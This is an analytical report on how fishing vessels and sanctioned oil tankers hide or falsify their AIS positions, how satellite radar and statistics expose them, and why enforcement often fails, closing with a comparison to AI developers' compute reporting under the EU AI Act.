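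"Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels" analyzes more than 3.7 billion AIS messages that fishing vessels sent between 2017 and 2019. It excludes gaps between messages that were shorter than 12 hours, within 50 nautical miles of shore, or in areas where satellites would normally receive ten or fewer messages a day from each vessel. It counts a remaining gap as deliberate only if satellites received at least 14 messages from the vessel in the 12 hours before the gap. If a vessel's messages are arriving regularly and then stop for half a day in an area with good reception, the vessel has probably switched off its transponder.

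The researchers tested this rule on gaps that another satellite company had labelled. About 86% of the gaps it flagged were deliberate, and it wrongly flagged 3.7% of the non-deliberate gaps. They had chosen the rule mainly to avoid false accusations. Its overall accuracy score implies that it caught only about half of the deliberate gaps in the test set.

The rule flagged 55,368 gaps, and more than 40% of the fishing vessels in the study area had at least one. These gaps hid between 3.2% and 6.0% of the vessels' time at sea, or more than 4.9 million hours at the upper end. The lower figure caps each gap at two weeks because the researchers' two methods of estimating where a silent vessel had been gave different results for longer gaps.

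Tuna purse seiners, which encircle schools of fish with a net, hid the largest share of their time by disabling AIS, between 11% and 21%. Among the main fishing nations, Spanish vessels hid up to 14% of their time, American vessels up to 8% and Chinese vessels up to 5%. These figures rank honesty poorly, because a fleet that never carried AIS transponders would score zero.

### Why crews switch off

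Four areas accounted for about 40% of the hidden time: the waters next to Argentina's exclusive economic zone (16%), the northwest Pacific (13%), the waters off West Africa (8%) and an area near Alaska (3%). An exclusive economic zone is the area, usually extending 200 nautical miles from the coast, where a country controls fishing. Illegal fishing is a known concern in all of these areas except the one near Alaska, which has some of the most closely managed fisheries in the world.

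Welch and colleagues used a statistical model to compare the places where vessels disabled AIS with the places where they fished with it on. The best predictor overall was the presence of loitering refrigerated cargo ships, which can collect a catch at sea. These transfers are often legal, but they also let crews mix illegally caught fish with legal catch. Disabling was also common around 200 nautical miles from shore, and disproportionately so near disputed boundaries between countries. The *Oyang 77* disabled its AIS nine times beside Argentina's exclusive economic zone before the coast guard caught it, and the authorities charged it with fishing illegally inside the zone.

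Other patterns suggest lawful motives. Trawlers tended to disable AIS in the most productive water, probably to hide good fishing grounds from competitors. Purse seiners often disabled it near West Africa and in the Arabian Sea, where pirates were active. But the model can't establish motives, since a rich fishing ground attracts poachers as well as law-abiding crews who want to keep it secret.

A gap in a ship's AIS record can be misleading. In one case, a fishing vessel switched off its own AIS but left a second transponder running on its fishing gear, which showed that the vessel met a refrigerated cargo ship during the gap. Both ships had permission to make a transfer, even though the gap looks like an attempt to hide an illegal one.

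### Matching radar echoes to AIS

Studying gaps in AIS cannot reveal vessels that never transmit. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, 2024) used about 750,000 images from the European Space Agency's Sentinel-1 radar satellites to count them. The images covered just over 15% of the ocean from 2017 to 2021, mostly near coasts, where more than three-quarters of industrial activity takes place.

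A metal ship reflects radar strongly and appears as a bright spot on a darker sea. The researchers' software marked a pixel as a possible vessel if its brightness x was far above that of the surrounding water:

x > μ + n·σ

Here μ is the average brightness of the surrounding water and σ is its standard deviation, a measure of how much the brightness varies. The researchers set n between 14 and 24, depending on the satellite and the period. A rough sea also reflects radar, but it raises μ and σ and therefore the threshold.

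A neural network then removed false detections and estimated each vessel's length, with a typical error of about 22 metres. A second network used the vessel's length and surroundings, such as water depth and distance from port, to predict whether it was fishing. It was right for about 90% of test vessels.

The hardest step was working out which echoes came from ships that were broadcasting. A ship's nearest AIS message might come several minutes before or after the image, and at 10 knots a ship moves about 300 metres a minute. The researchers used a year of AIS data to map where a ship of a given type and speed was likely to be after a given interval. They then scored each possible pairing of a ship with an echo:

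score = p × L_detect × L_match

In this formula, p measures how likely the ship was to be at the echo's position. L_detect is the chance that the radar would have detected the ship, and L_match reflects how well the ship's known length agrees with the length estimated from the image. The software accepted the best pairing, removed that ship and echo from the list, and repeated the process.

The researchers also had to choose the lowest score they would accept as a match. If the cut-off was too strict, they would count broadcasting ships as silent, and if it was too lenient, they would give silent ships the identities of other ships. They calculated that the radar should have made about 17 million detections of ships with AIS, and chose the cut-off that produced that many matches. This should make the totals roughly right even if some individual matches are wrong.

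The researchers estimated that about 63,300 detectable vessels were present at any moment, after adjusting for how often the satellites passed over each area. Nearly half were fishing vessels. Between 72% and 76% of the fishing vessels matched no public AIS track, compared with 21% to 30% of other vessels. The ranges mostly reflect uncertainty about which of the unmatched vessels were fishing.

Paolo and colleagues call these vessels "not publicly tracked", which is more accurate than calling them all dark. Some had no transponder or had switched it off, while others were broadcasting where satellite reception was poor or where governments restrict data from shore stations. Most of the unmatched cargo ships and tankers in Asia were in areas with poor reception, so many of them may have been transmitting normally.

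Because of the missing vessels, AIS data also misrepresent where fishing happens and make the most transparent fleets look the busiest. AIS data suggest that Europe and Asia have similar amounts of fishing, but Asia accounted for 70% of the fishing vessels that radar detected. In the Mediterranean, AIS shows more than ten times as much fishing in European waters as in African waters, while radar shows a fairly even split.

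### Why 6% and 75% do not conflict

| | Welch and colleagues | Paolo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Up to 6% | 72–76% |
| Share of what | Time at sea of fishing vessels that use AIS | Industrial fishing vessels that radar detected |
| Where | More than 50 nautical miles from shore, with good reception | Mainly coastal waters |
| What counts as missing | Time in gaps that were probably deliberate | Any vessel without a matching public AIS track |

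Suppose radar detects 100 fishing vessels and 25 of them match AIS tracks. If vessels with AIS deliberately keep it off 6% of the time, those 25 are about 94% of the AIS vessels present, which would number 26 or 27. Deliberate disabling then explains fewer than two of the 75 unmatched vessels. Even if the rule caught only about half of the deliberate gaps and the true rate is about 12%, disabling explains only three or four.

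This calculation is rough because the studies cover different waters, but it suggests that most of the missing vessels either carry no AIS or transmit where no public receiver picks them up. Many of these vessels break no rules, because the international AIS requirement exempts fishing vessels and national requirements vary.

Satellite radar also misses some vessels. Paolo and colleagues estimated that it detects more than 95% of vessels longer than 50 metres and about 80% of those between 25 and 50 metres, but the detection rate falls steeply for smaller ones. Since small vessels are also less likely to carry AIS, the true share of untracked fishing is probably higher than 75%.

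### Searching for a hidden fleet

If many vessels are silent in one place, it doesn't follow that there are secret fleets everywhere. Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar*, examined two remote areas where ships catch tuna with long lines of baited hooks. They used 15 radar images of the Indian Ocean north of Madagascar and nine of the Pacific between French Polynesia and Kiribati's Line Islands.

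The radar detected 493 vessels, of which 102 did not match an AIS broadcast. It missed about a quarter of the vessels that were broadcasting, nearly all of them small. It detected 60-metre vessels more than 90% of the time, but 20-metre vessels only about 20% of the time. Researchers can use these rates to estimate how many silent vessels the radar missed. If it detects half the vessels of a given size, each silent one it finds represents about two.

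This correction raised the estimated number of unmatched vessels from 88 to about 172 in the Indian Ocean and from 14 to about 19 in the Pacific. Silent vessels made up about 35% of the longline activity north of Madagascar and about 10% in the Pacific area.

There was almost no activity of any kind in the parts of French Polynesian and Kiribati waters that the images covered. Kroodsma and colleagues concluded that no large hidden fleet was operating there. Their detection rates make this conclusion convincing for larger vessels. The radar would detect about 55% of 40-metre vessels, so if ten had been in view and each detection were independent, it would have missed all ten only about three times in 10,000. It would have missed all of a group of ten 20-metre vessels about one time in ten. A fleet could also have arrived after the two months of imaging.

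In both areas, the silent vessels were fishing in roughly the same places as the broadcasting ones, so AIS gave a good map of where longliners fished but undercounted them. The silent vessels in the Indian Ocean may have been there legally. Nearly 40% of the registered tuna vessels from Taiwan and from the Seychelles did not appear in AIS data, and these two fleets did about 90% of the visible fishing. Neither fleet had a known requirement to use AIS at the time.

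### The fleet in North Korean waters

Radar found a hidden fleet off North Korea, where UN sanctions ban foreign fishing. In *Illuminating dark fishing fleets in North Korea* (2020), Park, Lee and colleagues identified more than 900 vessels of Chinese origin there in 2017 and more than 700 in 2018. They estimated that over the two years these vessels caught more than 164,000 tonnes of squid worth more than $440 million, about as much squid as Japan and South Korea caught together.

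The researchers needed several sensors because each one missed part of the fleet. Radar detected large metal vessels but not small wooden ones. A satellite that measures light at night detected boats using bright lamps to attract squid, but not trawlers without lamps. High-resolution photographs helped identify vessel types. The few vessels that used AIS had come from Chinese ports. The South Korean coast guard's counts largely agreed with the satellite estimates.

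The vessels' presence was enough to show that somebody had broken the law, whether or not they were broadcasting AIS signals. Park and colleagues explain that vessels without permission from both governments were breaking Chinese rules or violating North Korea's rights over its waters. If either government had approved the fishing, that government was breaching UN sanctions.

It is less clear whether exposing the fleet drove it away. Global Fishing Watch's *Illuminating dark fishing in North Korea* reports about 50% fewer vessels in the year after the study appeared in July 2020, but Park's *No longer a secret* mentions the COVID-19 pandemic as another possible reason. Paolo and colleagues later found an even denser untracked fleet off North Korea's west coast. Fishing there fell by 85% when North Korea closed its borders during the pandemic, even though the earlier study had publicised the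 eastern fleet instead. The border closure therefore looks like the more important cause.

### Two studies of protected areas

In July 2025, *Science* published two studies of fishing in marine protected areas that seemed to reach opposite conclusions. In *Little-to-no industrial fishing occurs in fully and highly protected marine areas*, Raynor, Orofino and colleagues (2025) found an average of one fishing vessel per 20,000 square kilometres, about a ninth of the density in unprotected coastal waters. In *Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing*, Seguin, Le Manach and colleagues (2025) found industrial fishing in 47% of coastal protected areas.

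Much of the difference comes from the areas they chose. Raynor and colleagues studied only areas where the law bans industrial fishing, and calculated average vessel density from the 455 that satellites photographed most often. Seguin and colleagues studied 6,021 areas, including many where industrial fishing is allowed. According to Beckwith's *Two studies reveal global patterns of industrial fishing across marine protected areas*, Seguin's team also grouped areas by an international classification based on how governments intend to manage them, while Raynor's team used one that considers the actual regulations. Counting the areas where any fishing occurs will also give a gloomier result than measuring the average number of vessels in them.

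The teams still disagree about why some areas have so little fishing. Seguin and colleagues found that an area's size and remoteness mattered more than its official category. The University of Montpellier's *Most industrial fishing in marine protected areas goes unmonitored* argues that governments have tended to protect places where few vessels fished anyway. Raynor emphasises that crews mostly respect bans but acknowledges in GIJN's *Using AI and Satellites to Track Illegal Fishing in Marine Protected Areas* that her team cannot tell whether enforcement or location explains the low level of fishing. Comparing fishing in the same waters before and after a ban would help settle this.

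Seguin and colleagues could not match 67% of their detections to public AIS tracks, and the share rose to 80% in the areas with the strictest official category. In the areas Raynor's team studied, AIS missed almost 90% of the fishing vessels that radar detected, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Satellites show that strictly protected marine areas exclude industrial fishing*. The shares may be higher in stricter areas because poachers avoid transmitting, but differences in vessel size or reception could also explain the pattern.

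The percentage of vessels that are untracked can be high even when there are very few vessels. If nine of the ten fishing vessels in an area aren't broadcasting on AIS, AIS misses 90% of them, but a fishing ban there may still be working well.

### How much a silent vessel should worry an inspector

Bayes' theorem gives a way to calculate how much silence should raise suspicion. Let p be the share of vessels in an area that are fishing illegally, a the chance that an illegal vessel is silent, and b the chance that a law-abiding vessel is silent. Then

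probability that a silent vessel is fishing illegally = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of vessels are fishing illegally and that 75% of those do not broadcast AIS. The 5% is invented. The 75% comes from a review, which Kroodsma and colleagues cite, of about 200 vessels with reported cases of forced labour, only about a quarter of which broadcast AIS. Other offenders may behave differently.

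| Law-abiding vessels that are silent | Silent vessels that are fishing illegally |
|---|---|
| 75%, as in a region where few vessels carry AIS | 5% |
| 35%, similar to the area north of Madagascar | 10% |
| 10%, similar to the Pacific longline area | 28% |
| 1%, as under a well-enforced requirement | 80% |

In the top row, silence is no evidence that a vessel is illegal, because law-abiding vessels are just as likely to be silent. In the bottom row, it is enough to justify sending a patrol. The result depends much more on how many law-abiding vessels are silent than on how many illegal ones are. If every illegal vessel were silent, instead of 75% of them, the figure in the second row would rise only from 10% to 13%.

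The review *Casting light on the workings of illegal fishing markets* suggests that the many untracked vessels could mean there is much more illegal fishing than earlier estimates indicated, though it accepts that a missing signal doesn't prove a vessel is fishing illegally. That may be true, but the number of untracked vessels is weak evidence for it in places where most vessels fishing legally are untracked too.

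When a vessel that normally transmits goes silent, the cause is usually technical. Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2024), in *Unseen overlap between fishing vessels and top predators in the northeast Pacific*, found that deliberate disabling accounted for only 11% to 16% of the activity hidden by gaps in that region. Filtering out gaps in areas with poor reception makes the remaining ones stronger evidence of deliberate disabling, but crews can have lawful reasons for switching off, such as avoiding pirates. Repeated gaps don't prove wrongdoing either, because a crew that habitually hides its best fishing grounds will also produce them.

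Inspectors can learn more by comparing transponder gaps with other records. Welch and colleagues compared deliberate gaps in transponder signals within shark habitats with the shark catches that countries reported to the tuna commission for the eastern Pacific. The two mostly rose together, but seven areas had many hidden vessels and few reported sharks. Mexican vessels accounted for 90% of the hidden activity in those areas, weighted by its overlap with sharks, yet Mexico reported catching only four sharks.

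The researchers estimated that fleets might have caught 30,000 to 48,000 sharks there beyond the 35,332 reported. They think this is probably too high, because a vessel near sharks may not catch any, and some countries may not have understood that they had to report sharks. The comparison is more useful for deciding where to send observers than for estimating the unreported catch.

### Compulsory vessel monitoring

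Many governments also require fishing vessels to carry a vessel monitoring system (VMS), which sends their positions privately to the authorities. Crews cannot legally switch it off. Competitors cannot receive its messages, so crews don't need to switch it off to hide their position from them, which is one of the main honest reasons for switching off AIS. A missing VMS signal should therefore be much stronger evidence of wrongdoing than a missing AIS signal.

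VMS also explains why the gaps near Alaska are less worrying than those near Argentina. When American trawlers switched off AIS, US authorities could still track them through VMS. The vessels near Argentina were mostly from distant countries, whose governments rarely share VMS data, so Argentina's coast guard probably couldn't track them.

Part of the Pacific falls under two tuna commissions, and Kroodsma and colleagues found it unclear whether vessels there must report to both. In one commission's data for 2019, South Korean vessels set only 36% as many hooks in the area as in the other's data.

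VMS is compulsory, but it is still cooperative surveillance, and *A Synergic Integration of AIS Data and SAR Imagery to Monitor Fisheries* groups it with AIS. In a dispute over the Russian fishing vessel *Palmer*, VMS data conflicted with independent evidence.

On 1 January 2020, a New Zealand patrol aircraft photographed the *Palmer* apparently fishing in Antarctic waters that were closed for the season. Dialogue Earth's *Controversy over Russian vessel in Antarctica reveals CCAMLR shortcomings* reports that Russia replied that VMS data put the vessel 800 nautical miles away. A vessel travelling at 12 knots would need almost three days to cover that distance, so a small clock or position error could not explain the discrepancy.

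According to its official record with CCAMLR, the international commission that manages fishing in the area, the vessel's VMS would be in a sealed box, and software would prevent anyone from entering data by hand. New Zealand nevertheless accused the *Palmer* of faking its VMS data. Russia answered that the photographs showed signs of editing and that the commission's inspection rules did not cover aerial patrols. It also refused to let the commission publish the VMS data.

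Dialogue Earth considers the suspicion well founded but the case not entirely clear-cut. New Zealand proposed adding the *Palmer* to the list of vessels involved in illegal fishing, but the commission decides by consensus, and Russia, which is a member, objected. The commission never settled the case, and the vessel kept its permission to fish.

A sealed transponder may stop a crew from changing its own reports, but outsiders still have to trust whoever controls the data. New Zealand had independent evidence, which most regulators lack, but it also needed a body that could decide the case without the consent of the vessel's government.

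The commission's members agreed in 2020 to set up an online group to exchange information about the *Palmer*. Nobody set it up, according to the Delegation of New Zealand's *Summary of information regarding the activities of the Russian-flagged fishing vessel Palmer*. ASOC, a coalition of Antarctic conservation groups, recorded that members received no official report on the vessel at the 2021 meeting and could not agree on the secretariat's recommendations about VMS (ASOC 2022).

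## Oil tankers that hide or falsify their positions

Most of the fishing vessels missing from AIS probably had no legal duty to carry it. Large oil tankers on international voyages do, so they have less excuse for going silent or reporting false positions. Some operators take the risk because moving oil under sanctions can pay very well. The tanker *Skipper*, which US forces seized near Venezuela in December 2025, was worth about $10 million and carried oil worth $120 million to $135 million, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Seeks Immediate Sale of Shadow Tanker After Landing Crude Oil Cargo*. A shipowner earns only a fraction of the cargo's value, but a few such voyages could pay for the ship.

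Analysts with satellite images often catch operators falsifying a tanker's position. That has rarely been enough to stop the trade, because the analysts often have no legal power over the ship.

### What counts as the shadow fleet

The "shadow fleet" or "dark fleet" is, roughly, the tankers that carry oil from countries under Western sanctions, mainly Russia, Iran and Venezuela. It grew sharply after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The EU banned seaborne imports of Russian oil, and the EU and G7 countries set a price cap that stops Russia from using their tankers and insurers unless the oil sells below a certain price. Russia responded by assembling a fleet that didn't need them (Caprile and Leclerc, *Russia's 'shadow fleet'*, European Parliament research service, 2024).

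Experts disagree about which tankers belong to the "shadow fleet". Some definitions depend on how a ship behaves. An IMO resolution of December 2023 lists criteria including avoiding inspections, lacking adequate liability insurance, switching off tracking systems and concealing identity, according to Lloyd's List. Others depend on who provides the ship's services. The KSE Institute, a research group at the Kyiv School of Economics, counts tankers that have carried Russian oil and have no links to the G7 countries and their partners.

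A tanker with a Chinese owner, a sound non-Western insurer and an accurate AIS signal could belong to the second group without meeting any of the IMO's criteria. The size of the fleet is therefore a poor guide to how many ships are deceptive.

The size estimates also cover different trades. *CIL Guide to Tracking Ships in the Dark Fleet* (Woon and Ong, 2025) gives a range of 600 to 1,400 ships. A researcher quoted in RUSI's *Alarm over 'exploding' rise in use of sanctions-busting shadow fleet* (2025) put the worldwide total at 900 to 1,200. For Russian oil alone, KSE Institute's *What Is Left of the Shadow Fleet to Sanction?* (2026) identifies 862 tankers since the start of 2023, 695 of which had been active since May 2025.

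Russia depends on these ships far more than Venezuela does. France's defence minister said in December 2026 that they carried 80% of Russia's oil exports, according to EU Insider's *Europe Agrees to Board More Shadow-Fleet Tankers*. *Why Did the United States Seize a Venezuelan Oil Shipment?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts their share of Venezuelan crude below 20% in late 2025.

Fernández-Villaverde, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Charting the Uncharted*, use a model to estimate that tankers carried 9.3 million tonnes of crude oil a month with AIS switched off between 2017 and 2023. An earlier version of the paper gave 7.8 million. The later version equates its figure with nearly half of the world's seaborne crude exports, which looks wrong. At about 7.3 barrels to the tonne, 9.3 million tonnes a month is roughly 2.2 million barrels a day. If that were nearly half of seaborne crude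 exports, the total would be under 5 million barrels a day, in a world oil market that CSIS puts at 106 million.

### Silence, false positions and borrowed identities

Tankers in this trade stop transmitting their positions mostly to hide where they load oil or that they are transferring it to or from another ship at sea. After one or two such transfers, a buyer may find it hard to tell where the oil came from.

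The AIS signal of the *Bella 1*, a very large tanker under US sanctions, disappeared near Sri Lanka on 24 March 2025 and reappeared in Iranian waters on 1 July. CSIS's *What the Bella-1 Teaches Us About Targeting Shadow Fleets* reports that the signal then disappeared another 17 times in and around those waters before mid-November. CSIS thinks the ship was probably transferring Iranian oil, but accepts that only satellite images could confirm this. Some of the gaps it lists are weak evidence that the ship was hiding. Two in the Atlantic lasted six or seven hours, and the main study of deliberate AIS gaps in fishing excluded any shorter than 12 hours. Poor reception is much less likely to explain the gap from March to July.

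A false position can hide a port call without leaving a gap in the ship's AIS track. *Russia's shadow fleet* (Johnson, 2025) describes a tanker that was broadcasting a position in the Black Sea near Bulgaria and Romania while a satellite image showed it hundreds of miles away, near the Russian port of Taman. Johnson notes that motives are often unclear, but that ships in this trade falsify positions to avoid scrutiny by authorities or insurers. A false track may therefore be useful even if it wouldn't fool a navy, because an insurer or trader who checks only AIS will find nothing wrong.

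A tanker can borrow another ship's name or number, or another country's flag. A ship's flag state is the country that registers it and whose law applies on board. A ship has a false flag if it claims a registration that the country never gave it. Some countries without an international register have discovered ships claiming their nationality, according to Ship & Bunker's *IMO Calls for Coordinated Action Against Fraudulent Ship Registries* (2026).

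The tanker *Bella 1* had falsely claimed to be on Guyana's register. In December 2025, with US forces in pursuit, it stopped transmitting again. It reappeared near the Azores on 30 December as the *Marinera*, with a new radio identity number and a Russian registration. The change came too late to hide the ship, and US forces boarded it on 7 January 2026.

### The *Skipper*, July to December 2025

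The US Treasury sanctioned the 333-metre tanker *Skipper* in November 2022, when it was named *Adisa*. SkyTruth, a non-profit that monitors activity at sea, compared the ship's AIS track for 2025 with satellite images and found one case of outside interference and two long periods of probable falsification.

| Date in 2025 | Position on AIS | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 July | Circling at an Iranian oil terminal for 33 minutes | The pattern fits outside interference |
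| 6 July | Elsewhere in the Persian Gulf | A radar image shows no ship there |
| 8 July | On a track towards Iraqi waters | Ship trackers place it at Iran's Kharg Island oil terminal |
| 18 November | Off Guyana | A satellite image shows it at Venezuela's José oil terminal |

According to SkyTruth's *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* (2026), the false track in July began a few hours after the interference ended. The ship's unrealistic reported movements were the first sign that the track was false. At 02:39 UTC on 6 July, a Sentinel-1 radar satellite passed over the reported position and detected no vessel.

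If the *Skipper* had been where it reported, the chance of an empty image would have been less than one in 20, based on the detection rate from the fishing-fleet counts, and probably far less for such a large ship. The empty image was therefore strong evidence that the reported position was false, though it couldn't show where the tanker was. The monitoring group TankerTrackers placed it at Kharg Island two days later.

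The tanker next sailed to the Chinese coast and back, and its AIS positions on that voyage matched satellite images. It then went around South Africa to the northern coast of South America. AIS showed it drifting off Guyana from 27 October to 8 December. However, *U.S. Seizure of Shadow Fleet Tanker 'Skipper' Ends Years-Long Sanctions-Evasion Run* (Schuler, 2025) reproduces a Planet Labs satellite image that shows it off José on 18 November.

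Each long false track covered a visit to an oil terminal in a country under sanctions, and the positions in between were accurate. Outside interference would be unlikely to coincide with one ship's loading schedule across two oceans, although the crew could have used the real interference on 5 July as an excuse.

Shipping documents provided a separate check. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seeks Forfeiture of Oil Tanker* describes a court complaint alleging that the *Skipper* loaded about 1.8 million barrels at José in November. Bills of lading, which record what a ship is carrying and for whom, assigned 1.1 million of those barrels to Cuba's state oil importer. The ship was also falsely presented as registered in Guyana. US forces seized it on 10 December under a court warrant. The next day, with the ship in US custody, its AIS was on again and showed it heading north near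 St Vincent and the Grenadines, according to The Maritime Executive's *Seized Shadow Fleet Tanker Gets Under Way in U.S. Coast Guard Custody* (2025).

These are still allegations. In April 2026 the owner asked for the case to be dismissed, arguing that the court had no jurisdiction (Reed Smith's *High Seas Vessel Forfeitures Face Constitutional Headwinds*).

US forces seized the ship more than three years after it was sanctioned. In the last two years before the seizure, it loaded over seven million barrels of Iranian crude, according to the complaint as reported in The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Seeks Forfeiture for Tanker and Oil Cargo Seized off Venezuela* (2026). That is almost four times the cargo it was carrying when US forces boarded it.

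### Did silence give way to false positions?

As monitoring improved, operators would have had reason to switch from turning off their transponders to broadcasting false positions, because a gap in a tanker's track attracts attention and a plausible false track may not. American Action Forum's *Oil in the Shadows* argues that vessel operators have become more sophisticated at exploiting gaps in tracking systems, which is compatible with such a shift.

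The evidence that tankers are shifting from silence to false positions is weak. The *Bella 1* relied heavily on silence in 2025, the same year the *Skipper* was broadcasting false positions. The *Skipper* had used both methods, according to The Washington Times (2025). Showing a shift would require measurements of the hours of silence and the hours of false positions for the same tankers over several years, and none of these accounts includes them. Analysts also have more satellite images than they used to, so they would find more false positions even if crews sent no more of them than before.

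The figures for false flags are clearer. Ship & Bunker reported that the IMO's database listed 529 ships with false flags in April 2026 and 587 in November. Better reporting probably explains some of this increase, since the IMO adds a ship only after someone reports its false flag. The data company Kpler counted 354 ships at risk of using false flags in October 2026, up from 157 in November 2025, according to FleetLeaks' *Maritime Risk Soars* (2026).

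But these figures may reflect enforcement more than monitoring. RUSI's *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying 'Round the Russian Flag?* explains that fewer registers would accept the tankers, and that false flags became riskier as governments detained more ships. Russian registrations then rose sharply in late 2025 and early 2026. Joining the Russian register makes a tanker's declared nationality more accurate, but also makes the ship harder to stop.

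When Russian oil sells below the price cap, Western companies can legally ship and insure it, so there is less demand for shadow tankers. CSIS noted that this had happened by December 2025. A fall in deceptive behaviour that winter could therefore have been caused by lower oil prices rather than by satellites.

### Why exposed tankers kept sailing

On 1 December 2026, Spanish sailors from an EU naval force boarded the *Soufia 1*, a tanker under sanctions, in the Arabian Sea. Its master cooperated. The sailors examined and photographed its registration papers, consulted others, and confirmed that it had no valid flag before letting it go.

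On the high seas, a warship generally needs the flag state's consent to board a foreign ship. Article 110 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea allows a visit without that consent when there are reasonable grounds to suspect that the ship has no nationality. But the right to check a ship's papers does not automatically include a right to seize it for breaking sanctions, as gCaptain's *EU Releases Stateless Shadow Fleet Tanker Following Landmark Indian Ocean Boarding* (2026) explains. On 13 November, EU forces in the Mediterranean found that the tanker *Midag* had a false flag and allowed it to continue (The Insider's *EU forces board Russian "shadow fleet" tanker* (2026)).

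A valid flag protects a ship much better. Many tankers use flags of convenience, meaning their owners register them in countries with few requirements and often little interest in enforcing other countries' sanctions. If the country of registration refuses to act, a foreign navy usually can't. A genuine Russian flag adds the risk of a military confrontation. In May 2025, Estonia said Russia had sent a fighter jet after the Estonian navy tried to divert a suspected shadow tanker. European navies are also short of ships and crews, according to MarineLink's *Western Allies Consider More Ship Boardings to Disrupt Russian Shadow Fleet* (2026).

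The owners may also be hard to find, and a fine has little effect if the company that owes it can disappear. The US complaint linked the *Skipper* first to a Marshall Islands company and later to one in the Seychelles, while a shipping database gave its owner an address in Nigeria.

China and India are the main buyers of Russian oil, and CSIS describes China as Iran's only oil customer. More than a quarter of China's oil imports come from Russia, Iran and Venezuela. A buyer whose government doesn't enforce the sanctions may already know where the oil came from and not mind, in which case the buyer learns nothing useful when a tanker's false track is exposed.

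AI regulators could face the same problem if a developer misreported its training compute at a data centre abroad. Proving the report false would help only if the regulator, or a government willing to cooperate with it, had some power over the developer, its suppliers or its customers.

### Where consequences followed

Governments have most often responded by putting individual ships on sanctions lists, which generally bars people and companies under their jurisdiction from dealing with those ships. This can work quickly. At least 65 tankers dropped anchor within days of the United States announcing a large sanctions package on 10 January 2025, according to Maritime Logistics Professional's *UN*.

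The effect over a longer period is smaller. A British minister told Parliament in January 2026 that Russian oil cargoes on ships Britain sanctioned in the first half of 2025 fell by an estimated 28% in the three months after the sanctions, a drop worth about $4.5 billion (Parallel Parliament's *Russia* (2026)). Most of the cargoes evidently continued, and the estimate covers only the sanctioned ships, so it doesn't show how much oil moved to others. The minister also said that building the fleet and replacing lost ships had cost Russia at least $14 billion, which suggests that sanctions make the trade more expensive even where they don't stop it.

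KSE Institute's counts also suggest that some tankers kept carrying Russian oil after a government listed them. Of its 862 tankers, 583 were on at least one government's list by June 2026, and 695 had carried Russian oil since May 2025, so at least 416 were in both groups (583 + 695 − 862). Some of the 416 may have last carried Russian oil before a government listed them, but it is unlikely that all of them did.

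Listing the tankers that carry the most oil would help. Of the 194 tankers that KSE Institute thought the EU could still usefully list, 46 carried 83% of the group's oil.

Insurers have influence because a tanker without credible cover is a financial risk to every coast it passes. The price cap relied on this influence, since Western insurers could not cover oil sold above the cap. Part of the trade moved to other insurers, and an advisory on the US Treasury's website (OFAC) warns that some of these may be unable to pay for a major accident. None of the figures for the sanctions' effects measures the insurers' contribution separately. Governments are now trying to use insurance more directly. gCaptain's *More Than 20 Nations Agree to Step Up Boardings* (2026) reports that some participants at a conference in Paris on 4 December 2026 planned systems requiring ships to report their insurance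 when they cross the participants' territorial waters. The European Commission has proposed banning ships insured in Russia.

Ports have an advantage over navies because a ship that wants to enter has to accept inspection. The IMO's 2023 resolution recommended that ports inspect ships more closely if they deliberately switch off tracking or hide their identity (MarineLink's *IMO Adopts Tougher Resolution to Tackle Illicit 'Shadow' Fleet*). But the resolution isn't binding, and a tanker that sails only between willing ports may never face a strict inspection. Inspectors also need to check certificates with the authorities that supposedly issued them, because an unchecked certificate is just another self-report. The Paris Memorandum of Understanding, an agreement under which European and Canadian authorities coordinate port inspections, raised concerns about fraudulent certificates in June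 2026 (Maritime Logistics Professional's *Paris MoU Tackles Fraudulent Certificates* (2026)).

Companies that supply fuel to ships have a strong reason to make that check. Ship & Bunker reports that fuel suppliers can no longer trust a certificate of registry, and that a government may sanction them too if they refuel a listed ship.

Boardings became much more common in 2026. European countries seized more than a dozen suspected shadow tankers that year, and the United States had seized ten by February, of which it returned at least two (Baird Maritime's *US seeks ownership of oil tanker and 1.8 million barrels*). The threat of boarding changed some routes. In January 2026, a growing number of tankers were sailing around the west of Britain to avoid the English Channel, according to RUSI's *Russia's ghost fleet gliding through Channel despite UK's pledge to act* (2026). They still reached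 their destinations, but the detour took longer and cost more.

The governments in Paris promised more boardings but created no new legal power to seize ships. Dealing with a seized tanker is also slow and expensive. The United States was paying $15,000 a day to store the *Skipper*'s oil on land. The tanker *Smyrtos*, which British forces seized in the English Channel in June 2026, was still anchored off the south coast of England more than five months later with over 113,000 tonnes of oil on board (Schuler, 2026, *UK-Seized Shadow Fleet Tanker Still Laden With Russian Oil*).

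## What AI developers report about training compute

Satellite images often exposed tankers' false positions, but the governments that wanted to act had little power over the ships. The European Union has more power over large AI developers, which it can fine hundreds of millions of euros for breaking its rules, but nobody outside the company can directly measure how much compute went into a model.

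Regulators can check whether a developer's figures are consistent by calculating training compute in two standard ways. When developers report honestly, the results usually agree to within a factor of two. A much larger gap suggests a mistake or a false report. But both calculations use the developer's own numbers, so agreement doesn't prove that the total is correct.

### Who has to report

The EU's AI Act has the most direct requirement, which applies to general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP could pose a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission, with evidence, within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold or of learning that it will.

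The most detailed analysis of this rule is *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025). The Commission's Joint Research Centre published it, but outside experts wrote it and it doesn't represent the Commission's position. They think developers usually know one to three weeks before the main training run begins that a model will cross the threshold. The first figure a regulator receives may therefore be a forecast.

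A developer whose model crosses the threshold must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from hackers. The developer can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its compute. The Commission can also apply these duties to a model below the threshold by classifying it as a systemic risk.

The Act also requires developers to keep technical documentation on their general-purpose models, including those below the threshold. The documentation must cover the compute used, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, can ask to see it.

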